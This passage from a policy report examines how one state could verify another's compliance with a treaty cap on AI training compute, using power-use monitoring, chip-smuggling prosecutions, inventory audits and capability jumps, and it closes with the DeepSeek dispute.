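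| Chips | H100-equivalents at 130 MW | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 29 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger in 2026 | 62,000 | 47 |
| Google's own chips, as at Omaha in 2026 | 109,000 | 27 |
| Google's own chips, as projected at Omaha for 2028 | 298,000 | 10 |

With the hardware in the last row, a 10 MW site would need about four months instead of a year. A treaty limit set in FLOP therefore becomes harder to monitor by satellite as chips improve.

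These calculations also assume 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers, the time in the first row falls from 29 days to about 15.

These uncertainties multiply. Suppose State A estimates 130 MW from the cooling equipment and knows that the site ran for 29 days. If the real power was lower by a factor of 1.4 and the chips were Ascends running at 30% of their rated speed, the total was 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the power was higher by the same factor and the chips were Google's 2026 mix, running at 50% in 8-bit arithmetic, the total was 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but the legal limit is well inside this range. State A would need to know the chip type before it could say much about whether a site this size had exceeded the limit. At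 a 1,000 MW site, even the assumptions behind the low estimate would put a month's work above the limit.

### What else draws the same power

All of this assumes that the site was training a model. At a declared data centre the obvious alternative is inference, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the power needs of the two as comparable. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so in hourly records it resembles a steady industrial load. The power used for inference varies with the number and difficulty of users' requests. But a steady load can have causes other than training alone. Operators can run training and inference on the same chips, and *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) finds, in a modelled data centre, that total demand is smoother when user requests take priority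 and training fills the remaining capacity. Large scientific simulations can also keep the same chips busy for weeks.

If State A doesn't know what kind of site it is looking at, there are many more possibilities. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants all run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, a range given with only 70% confidence. The estimate probably missed many in China, and builders have added more since. They also cite the US Energy Information Administration, which has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. These mines average 75 MW each, and the largest reach 500 MW. Given their combined capacity, at most 79 of them could reach 130 MW.

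No worldwide count of sites at 130 MW seems to have been published, and State A would in any case need a narrower count of the large, steady loads in State B that it cannot account for. If there are 50 of these and one conceals a training run, State A has a 2% chance of accusing the right site based on power use alone. It would need other indicators to shorten the list. Some are fairly easy to get, such as ore deliveries, which suggest that a site is a smelter rather than a data centre.

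State B could also keep a hidden site off the list by powering it with its own generators. No utility would then have a record of the load, though the site would still have generators and give off heat.

### Whether the pattern of power use reveals training

Hourly records are too coarse to distinguish training from inference, but faster measurements look promising. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, try to detect this pattern in the power use of a whole facility.

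The rhythm of a training run's electricity use drifts because chips overheat and one slow component delays all the others, so a test for a single fixed frequency soon loses track of it. The detector instead traces the most plausible path of the changing frequency, a technique borrowed from sonar. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of the training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the samples without one. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

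Only one of the eight tested ways of disguising the rhythm worked against the detector. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a wrong flag in 0.1% of cases. In small trials, training with the disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result, which would make the unusual power use last longer.

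These numbers are impressive, but they all come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they constructed the inference load themselves. They deliberately made it noisy, which helps, but real facilities may contain things they didn't model. The detector also responds to any load with a similar cycle, whether or not it is training. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a body that monitored 100 innocent sites would wrongly flag one about every ten days, assuming that the real sites behave like the simulated ones.

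A training rhythm in a site's electricity use could also come from legal training, because the reference agreement allows undeclared runs below 10^26 FLOP. A site that trains ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, one after another, could show a rhythm for the same 29 days as a site that illegally trains one large model. The rhythm often differs between runs because it depends on the size of the model and the arrangement of the chips, so a sudden change might show where one run ended and another began. Nobody appears to have tested whether this is reliable enough to support an accusation.

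Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements closer to the chips, on real hardware. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip adjusted the model's parameters. When they disguised training in four ways, their improved detector caught at least 99% of it in three cases and 48% to 88% in the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a special rule raised the fourth result to at least 98%. A state would have time to develop disguises that the researchers had not thought of, so the results against unfamiliar methods matter most.

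The sensors already built into the chips can also be used to detect hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this with 98.2% accuracy on average, but only about 43% against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp point out the more basic weakness that the operator's own software reads these sensors and could report false values or replay old ones.

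These instruments cannot help State A find an undeclared building, because State B would have to allow them into its data centres. The reference agreement requires monitoring only for declared runs, so the parties would need a further rule to put meters on every declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such meters to check that the computing work an operator reports adds up to the total implied by its power use. This could expose a large gap without anyone having to recognise training from its pattern of power use. But the paper lists unsolved technical problems, including how to predict the power that a given piece of work should need.

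### Comparison with seismic monitoring

Power use and seismic waves both become weaker evidence below a certain size, and a cheat can try to stay under that threshold. If the 20-site run from the nuclear comparison splits 130 MW equally, each site draws 6.5 MW, which is below the level where satellites are reliable. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres work as one, which is partly why they recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about energy monitoring.

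State A has one large advantage over the seismologists because unusual power use goes on for weeks, while a tremor lasts for seconds. If the best seismic station is under repair when a tremor happens, as it was in August 1997, nobody can record the event again. State A can order another satellite image, wait for the clouds to clear, or have a satellite take thermal images at night. It may even be able to raise the matter with State B while the machines are still running.

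Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders without the host country's consent, but the one-second rhythm in a training run's power use stops at the building's power supply. State A can see only the slower signs outside, which are ambiguous. It may not be able to see when the run ends, either. If State B then uses the same chips to serve the finished model, the site could still draw 130 MW the next day.

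## Chip purchases and missing chips as evidence

A hidden run needs chips that someone has to buy and deliver to a data centre, so State A can look for the run by tracking the hardware. Chip sales leave invoices, customs forms and bank transfers, often in several countries, and State A may see some of these before the run starts. But these records don't show how the chips are used, which is what half of the reference agreement covers.

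### From an order to a forbidden run

Six things have to happen between the order and the violation, and each needs its own evidence:

| Link | What can support it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Orders, invoices, bank transfers | The seller may never deliver, or the named buyer may be a front |
| Shipment | Customs forms, freight records | The labels may be false, or police may seize the boxes on the way |
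| Arrival | Import records, serial numbers, messages between traders | The goods may have gone on to a third country |
| Installation | Construction and cooling work, engineers, an inspector's count | The chips may be in storage or serve as spares |
| Operation | Power use, heat, network traffic | Other machines may be producing the same signs |
| Forbidden run | Job logs, staff testimony | The chips may be doing inference or small, legal runs |

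State A needs only part of the chain to accuse State B of holding undeclared chips. It has to establish the links up to the chips' arrival and compare what it finds with State B's declaration. Accusing State B of a hidden training run requires all six links, but a procurement trail usually ends at the third because sellers and shippers rarely know what happens after delivery.

Recent smuggling prosecutions show how strong the first three links are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and an exporter who ships them without the required licence commits an offence whatever the buyer does with them. Prosecutors therefore have little reason to investigate whether the chips were installed or how they were used. The defendants are also traders, and a trader's violation of an American export rule does not necessarily put China in breach of any obligation.

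### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Investigators also seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper.

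Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney described it as a shell company with virtually no assets, and that some of the money came from a logistics firm in Hong Kong. A company with so few assets that buys tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips is almost certainly buying them for somebody else. The shipping papers hid both the customer and the goods. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu shipped the chips as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

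The department's $160 million figure includes attempted exports, so it is good evidence that chips were bought but much weaker evidence that they arrived. CyberScoop summarises the plea agreement as saying that Hsu's company sold chips worth that much to Chinese businesses, but if the seized chips are part of the total, at most about $110 million worth arrived.

Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, face charges in the same investigation, and The Wire China reports that both have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors allege that buyers acting for the network claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or other unrestricted countries. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Yuan allegedly helped arrange inspections of the relabelled chips and discussed what story to tell after the authorities detained a shipment. The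 Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against Gong dates the start of the alleged conduct to November 2023, two years before his arrest. State A might not have that long, because a large training run can finish in a month.

Hsu has agreed to cooperate, according to Covering Katy News, so prosecutors may have a witness who can explain what the papers were meant to hide. A trader like him would help State A prove that chips had arrived, but he would be less useful for proving a training run unless his customers had told him their plans.

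The Wire China notes that on the day the department announced the case, the US government was opening sales to China of the same model as many of the smuggled chips. A purchase that looks incriminating under one set of rules can be ordinary trade after the rules change, so State A has to judge each shipment by the rules in force at the time.

### The Supermicro servers

A larger case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked them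 in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the size of this smuggling scheme is the value of the purchases. The only diversions with a stated value took place between late April and mid-May 2025 and were worth at least $510 million. At a rough guess of $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server in 2025, $510 million buys about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Even at the speed of an H100, which is slower than some of the chips involved, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in seven to twelve months. If the allegations are true, a few weeks of smuggling supplied enough hardware for a training run that the reference agreement would require State B to declare.

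Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, to satisfy Supermicro's auditors in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Prosecutors also have encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them. These messages are most useful for proving that the servers reached China, because the official paperwork showed them going only as far as Southeast Asia.

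Sun initially pleaded not guilty, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial is now set for March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, so the charges against Liaw remain unproven. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not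 know of the scheme.

ServerNews also mentions that four Chinese universities with links to the army had obtained restricted Supermicro servers. This suggests that some servers reached China, but it does not show that they came by this route. An investigator would need to match serial numbers to establish that, which would be difficult if Sun moved the serial number stickers, as he is accused of doing.

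Neither this announcement nor the one about Gatekeeper explains what first made investigators suspicious. State A might be equally reluctant to reveal its first clue.

### Where other trails stop

Some chip orders are never filled. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused three men of conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a company in Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia responded that the men had failed its checks and received no chips from it. If that is right, an analyst who counted their orders would have included chips that never left the supplier, although the men could still have gone to another seller.

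Even published accounts can disagree about whether a shipment arrived. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over a Florida company, Janford Realtor, which despite its name allegedly traded in Nvidia chips. Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the group had successfully shipped at least 50 H200s to China. Dennis's account, written a year later using Justice Department releases, is probably right in saying that the group exported 400 older A100 chips and that agents stopped the 50 H200s.

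In the newest American case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth over $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore with false papers. The alleged buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. State B would also be responsible for private buyers, so smugglers could put it in breach of the declaration rule without its knowledge.

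In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the servers. The transactions were worth about $390 million. A minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but that the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Prosecutors could win without establishing where the servers ended up, because the alleged crime is deceiving the suppliers.

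American officials have also investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, helped Chinese customers evade the export rules. Megaspeed denied breaking the rules, Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, and neither government had announced charges by the end of 2025. A customer in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, so even if the purchase records are in order and State A knows where every chip is, it may not know whose models the chips are training.

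Few of these cases have reached sentencing. In one that did, a Chinese citizen received a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Dennis adds up four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026 and gets roughly $974 million. The sum combines servers that allegedly reached China, attempted exports, and, for the Florida case, the money the group received. It also mixes guilty pleas with untested charges. The figure is a rough measure of what prosecutors have found and is of little use for estimating total smuggling.

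Any estimate of the total has to span a wide range. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the chips were H100s, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 140,000 would take about 21 days. The estimate covers only 2024 and predates most of the cases above, so it may be badly out of date.

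It seems clear that chips are smuggled on a scale that matters, but when export controls make chips scarce, secret purchases give State A only weak evidence of a secret training run. Ordinary companies then have a commercial reason to buy chips secretly, and may want them for chatbots or for training runs far below any limit. If companies in State B could buy chips openly and only had to declare them, fewer would have a reason to hide a purchase, and a hidden purchase would be much more suspicious.

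Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are hard to use. Its spokesman told Maruccia that data centres are complex and that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, but its argument is still a fair reason not to assume that every smuggled chip is running. However, people who pay hundreds of millions of dollars for complete servers presumably expect to be able to use them.

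### Counting the chips

A country's whole stock can provide evidence even when State A has no lead on any single shipment. If State B must declare every covered chip, inspectors can check its books in the same way that an auditor checks a warehouse:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the number of chips that should be there, and the last is the number that inspectors find. Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, and call the result material unaccounted for. For State B, one year might look like this:

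| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,600,000 |
| Receipts | + 500,000 |
| Removals | − 100,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 |
| Counted at the end of the year | − 1,980,000 |
| Unaccounted | 20,000 |

An error of 1% sounds respectable for an inventory of this size. But if the missing chips are H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, as in the electricity example, they can do a great deal:

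20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The missing chips would draw about 26 MW, or less than 9 MW per building if split across three, which satellites could easily miss. State B could therefore carry out a forbidden run with chips whose absence most auditors would blame on sloppy bookkeeping.

### Why chips can be missing

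The gap may be a clerical error. If State B records a delivery of 2,500 eight-chip servers on 31 December but the lorries arrive on 2 January, its year-end records will include 20,000 chips that have not arrived. A clerk can also create a gap of any size by entering the number of servers in a column meant for chips.

Discarded chips could just as easily explain the gap. If 1% of the stock failed during the year and operators threw the dead chips away without recording it, that would account for all of the missing chips. Third, a company may have sold its old chips to a smaller one that hasn't declared them yet. That would break the declaration rule if the buyer is in State B, but the buyer might be using the chips for something harmless, such as running a customer-service chatbot. Fourth, State B may have hidden the chips.

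All four explanations produce the same 20,000 missing chips in the last row of the table, so inspectors need other evidence to distinguish them. A timing error disappears when they count again in January. If chips were scrapped, inspectors can examine the broken boards, provided the agreement requires operators to keep them. Resold chips can be found at the buyer's premises. An operator that is concealing chips can only offer an explanation, which it may be unable to support when inspectors ask to see the boards or contact the buyer.

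The pattern of errors also helps. Suppose State B keeps its chips at 200 sites of 10,000 each, and the count at each site is typically wrong by 1%, or 100 chips, in either direction. If the mistakes are independent, most of them cancel out, and the typical error in the national total is only:

100 × √200 ≈ 1,400 chips

A shortfall of 20,000 would be about 14 times that, far too large for independent errors to explain. But mistakes often have a common cause. If every site uses software that overlooks failed chips, the errors are all in the same direction and add up to the full 20,000. So before State A treats a gap as suspicious, it needs to know whether the sites' errors share a cause, as well as how large they are.

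State B could avoid an obvious gap by removing 5,000 chips a year for four years, only 0.25% of the stock each time. Inspectors who checked each year separately would see four small discrepancies. If they kept a running total, they would see the shortfall keep growing, whereas honest errors go up and down.

Missing chips are much easier to trace than missing uranium. A plant that processes uranium in bulk has to track it by weighing and sampling, which always leaves some measurement error. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can in principle establish which 20,000 are missing, when State B received them and who had them last. If most of them are the newest model and came through the same importer, it is much less plausible that they were scrapped.

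### When the books balance

A gap of zero does not prove that State B is honest, because it could use replica servers to hide missing chips. At eight chips per server, 2,500 replicas would cover the 20,000 chips missing in the table, and the Supermicro defendants are accused of staging thousands of replicas. Inspectors who read only the stickers would count the missing chips as present.

Replicas are easy to expose if inspectors can switch the servers on. State B's two million chips would fill 250,000 servers, of which 2,500, or 1%, would be fakes. Inspectors who test servers at random have this chance of finding at least one:

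1 − 0.99^number tested

With 300 tests, the chance is about 95%. The tests take a few weeks at most, but they work only if inspectors can choose any declared server without warning. If State B knows which warehouse they will visit, it can keep the fakes somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart suggest combining inspectors' counts with security cameras, so that declared chips cannot be removed between visits. They also describe chips that report their location by responding to signals from servers around the world. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,500 km from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. If State B extracts the key, another device can reply in the chip's place.

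None of this would reveal chips that State B never entered in its books, because they appear in neither the receipts nor the count and so create no discrepancy between them. Baker and colleagues say that, besides accounting for the use of known data centres, a verifier must separately check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. One way is to compare State B's receipts with foreign manufacturers' sales records. But smuggled chips appear in those records as deliveries to another buyer, such as the company in Southeast Asia that bought $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. If State B makes its own chips, there are no foreign sales records for them, so inspectors would have to count the chips as they leave the factory.

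## A sudden jump in capability as evidence

State A may miss the building, the power use and the chips, and suspect a run only when a company in State B releases a model far better than its last one. It could then argue backwards from the model to the run:

1. The new model is much better than earlier ones.
2. An improvement that large takes a training run above 10^26 FLOP.
3. Nobody declared such a run.
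4. So State B hid one.

The argument is attractive because State A can make it in public without revealing any satellites or informants. But a test score doesn't directly measure the number of operations used in training, so State A has to rely on assumptions to estimate it.

### Whether the model is much better

Test conditions can change a score as much as a new model can. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra. The same day, the ARC Prize foundation published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

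The difference came mainly from memory. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Neither gain required further training.

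Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had done the same. Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol when both used the standard set-up, so the improvement was real, but an analyst who relied on those reports would have overstated it.

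Combining many tests helps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using this formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 points and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

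Ho and colleagues also tried to detect sudden accelerations on this scale. In simulated data with a realistic amount of noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further, which seems right, because a government that treated each alarm as proof would make a lot of false accusations.

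### Whether the gain took a large run

One jump in the index had little to do with larger training runs. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Epoch AI's score for the best available model rose about four points, from 126 to 130. OpenAI then released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The smallest, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. The top score had risen nearly 13 points in the six months since June, or about two years' progress at the rate of models without this kind of reasoning.

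Developers had found a better form of post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most developers had been spending about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods improved post-training enough that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and match the earlier result. Epoch AI cautions that the tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests.

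GPT-5 seems to be a better model that came from a smaller training run. It scores more than 12 points above GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, but Epoch AI thinks its final training run probably used less computation. If State A had assumed that every better model needs a bigger run, it would probably have been wrong about which run was larger.

This comparison leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. If those are included, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after learning to scale up the new methods. Large runs still help, so a jump in capability is some evidence of a large run, but a good new idea can produce the same jump.

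### How efficiency changes the calculation

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If the improvement is steady:

FLOP needed now = FLOP needed then ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

Suppose a developer in State A declared a run of 10^27 FLOP eighteen months ago. A company in State B now releases an equally capable model without having declared anything. Whether it could have stayed below 10^26 depends on which estimate State A uses:

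| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after 18 months | Against the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 4.5 × 10^26 | Above |
| Pre-training of language models, to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.9 × 10^26 | Above |
| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 6.8 × 10^25 | Below |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | Below |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | Below |
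| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below |

If efficiency improves more slowly than about 4.6-fold a year, the company must have broken the limit or had some other help. At faster rates, the run could have been legal.

The lowest figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that matching a 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation by 2019. Scher and Thiergart use the 3-fold figure, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates between 3-fold and 4-fold a year, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. All of these would count against State B.

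The higher estimates use newer models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, which the 3-fold estimate mostly misses. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the required computation fell. The result depends heavily on how one combines the lines. Their median gives 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60-fold. MIRI expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

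Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have occasionally implied absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The 6-fold estimate has a different weakness. Separating better methods from bigger runs requires knowing how much capability rises with computation alone, and Ho and colleagues had suitable data on this for only three families of models. The three families implied rates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1-fold to 50-fold.

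Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold has an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. In the example, that interval puts the run between 2.8 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate can't settle whether State B broke the limit.

More data might not reduce this uncertainty much, because there may be no single rate. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the savings depend on the size of the run, a rate measured on small models may be wrong at 10^26. Developers also differ in skill, and State A needs to know how efficient this company was. The best evidence would be a description of the company's methods detailed enough for State A's laboratories to try them.

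All these rates describe how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody has already reached. If State B's model is better than every declared model, State A has no earlier run at that level to start the calculation from and would have to extrapolate, as an analyst in 2024 would have had to do with o1.

### Whether anyone declared the run

To check the declarations, State A has to know which run produced the model, and that can be hard to establish. Developers can release a model many months after training it, so the run may predate the agreement. The company may also have started from a model that someone else published and done only the post-training itself.

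Or it may have trained the model in another country. Chinese companies already rent American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If the country that hosted the chips declared the run, State B has hidden nothing. If the host did not declare it, the host has broken the agreement, and the parties would have to decide whether State B also "carried out" a run that one of its companies ordered abroad.

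### Other sources of a better model

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can save much of the computation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. At that ratio, a company could copy a 10^27 FLOP model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the limit. But DistilBERT was a small model, and the ratio may not hold for large ones.

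Current developers seem to depend on distillation to some extent. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, another Chinese company, has fallen behind schedule on its next large model partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. State A can also investigate this explanation at home, because copying a model through its public service requires sending it an enormous number of questions, and the company that runs the service may have records of them. Distillation more easily explains how a developer caught up than how it overtook everyone. If State B's model is better than any model it could have copied, State B may have distilled it from a hidden model of its own.

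A thief who copies a model's parameters doesn't need a training run. The theft would be serious, but it wouldn't break either rule of the reference agreement. The original developer could compare the two models, and if State B's company had published its parameters, a close match would be hard to explain as coincidence. Further training would make the match less close, and might not take much computation.

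A developer can also raise a finished model's score by letting it reason for longer. In the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. Scores don't rise steadily with the setting, though. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, and the maximum setting cost less in total than the low one. State A should therefore compare models at similar settings, which it can do itself if the new model is publicly available.

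The apparent gain in capability may not be real. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Developers can also raise scores by training for the kinds of question that popular tests contain. New, unpublished questions expose a leak, and a range of practical tasks would help detect this narrower training.

### The DeepSeek dispute

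The closest real case concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. On Epoch AI's index they score 133.1 and 139.7, a rise of 6.6 points in 25 days. Only o1 had scored higher than R1 at the time. The dispute was about cost, export controls and copying, because no treaty limited DeepSeek's training.

DeepSeek's technical report said that V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this came to about $5.6 million. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which many people who quoted it failed to mention. At 40% of 10^15 operations per second, the reported hours give:

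2.788 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a twenty-fifth of the reference agreement's limit, and MIRI's draft treaty gives about the same total for R1.

Sceptics thought DeepSeek had far more hardware. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that it had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types, including weaker ones made for China. DeepSeek would have needed almost four years to reach 10^26 FLOP with 2,048 chips, but only about 58 days with 50,000 H100s. It could have carried out a much bigger run with the larger number, but having that many chips is not evidence that it did.

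John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House committee on China, wrote a letter citing internal Nvidia records that match DeepSeek's figure. According to The Hans India's *Nvidia’s Support to DeepSeek Raises U.S. Concerns*, the records put V3's training at only 2.788 million GPU hours and mention that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. The sentence he quotes about the hours is also in the summary of DeepSeek's technical report, so Nvidia may have copied it. The engineers' help is better evidence because it is a specific reason the run could have been small.

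OpenAI offered another explanation in January 2025, when it said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that on 23 February 2026 a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, which US rules bar from export to China. He said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and the model had probably relied on distilling American models. He would not say how the government knew.

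DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls without addressing the facts, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had no information about the case, according to TechRider.ro's *SUA*. The US government considered blacklisting DeepSeek over alleged help to China's military and intelligence services but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

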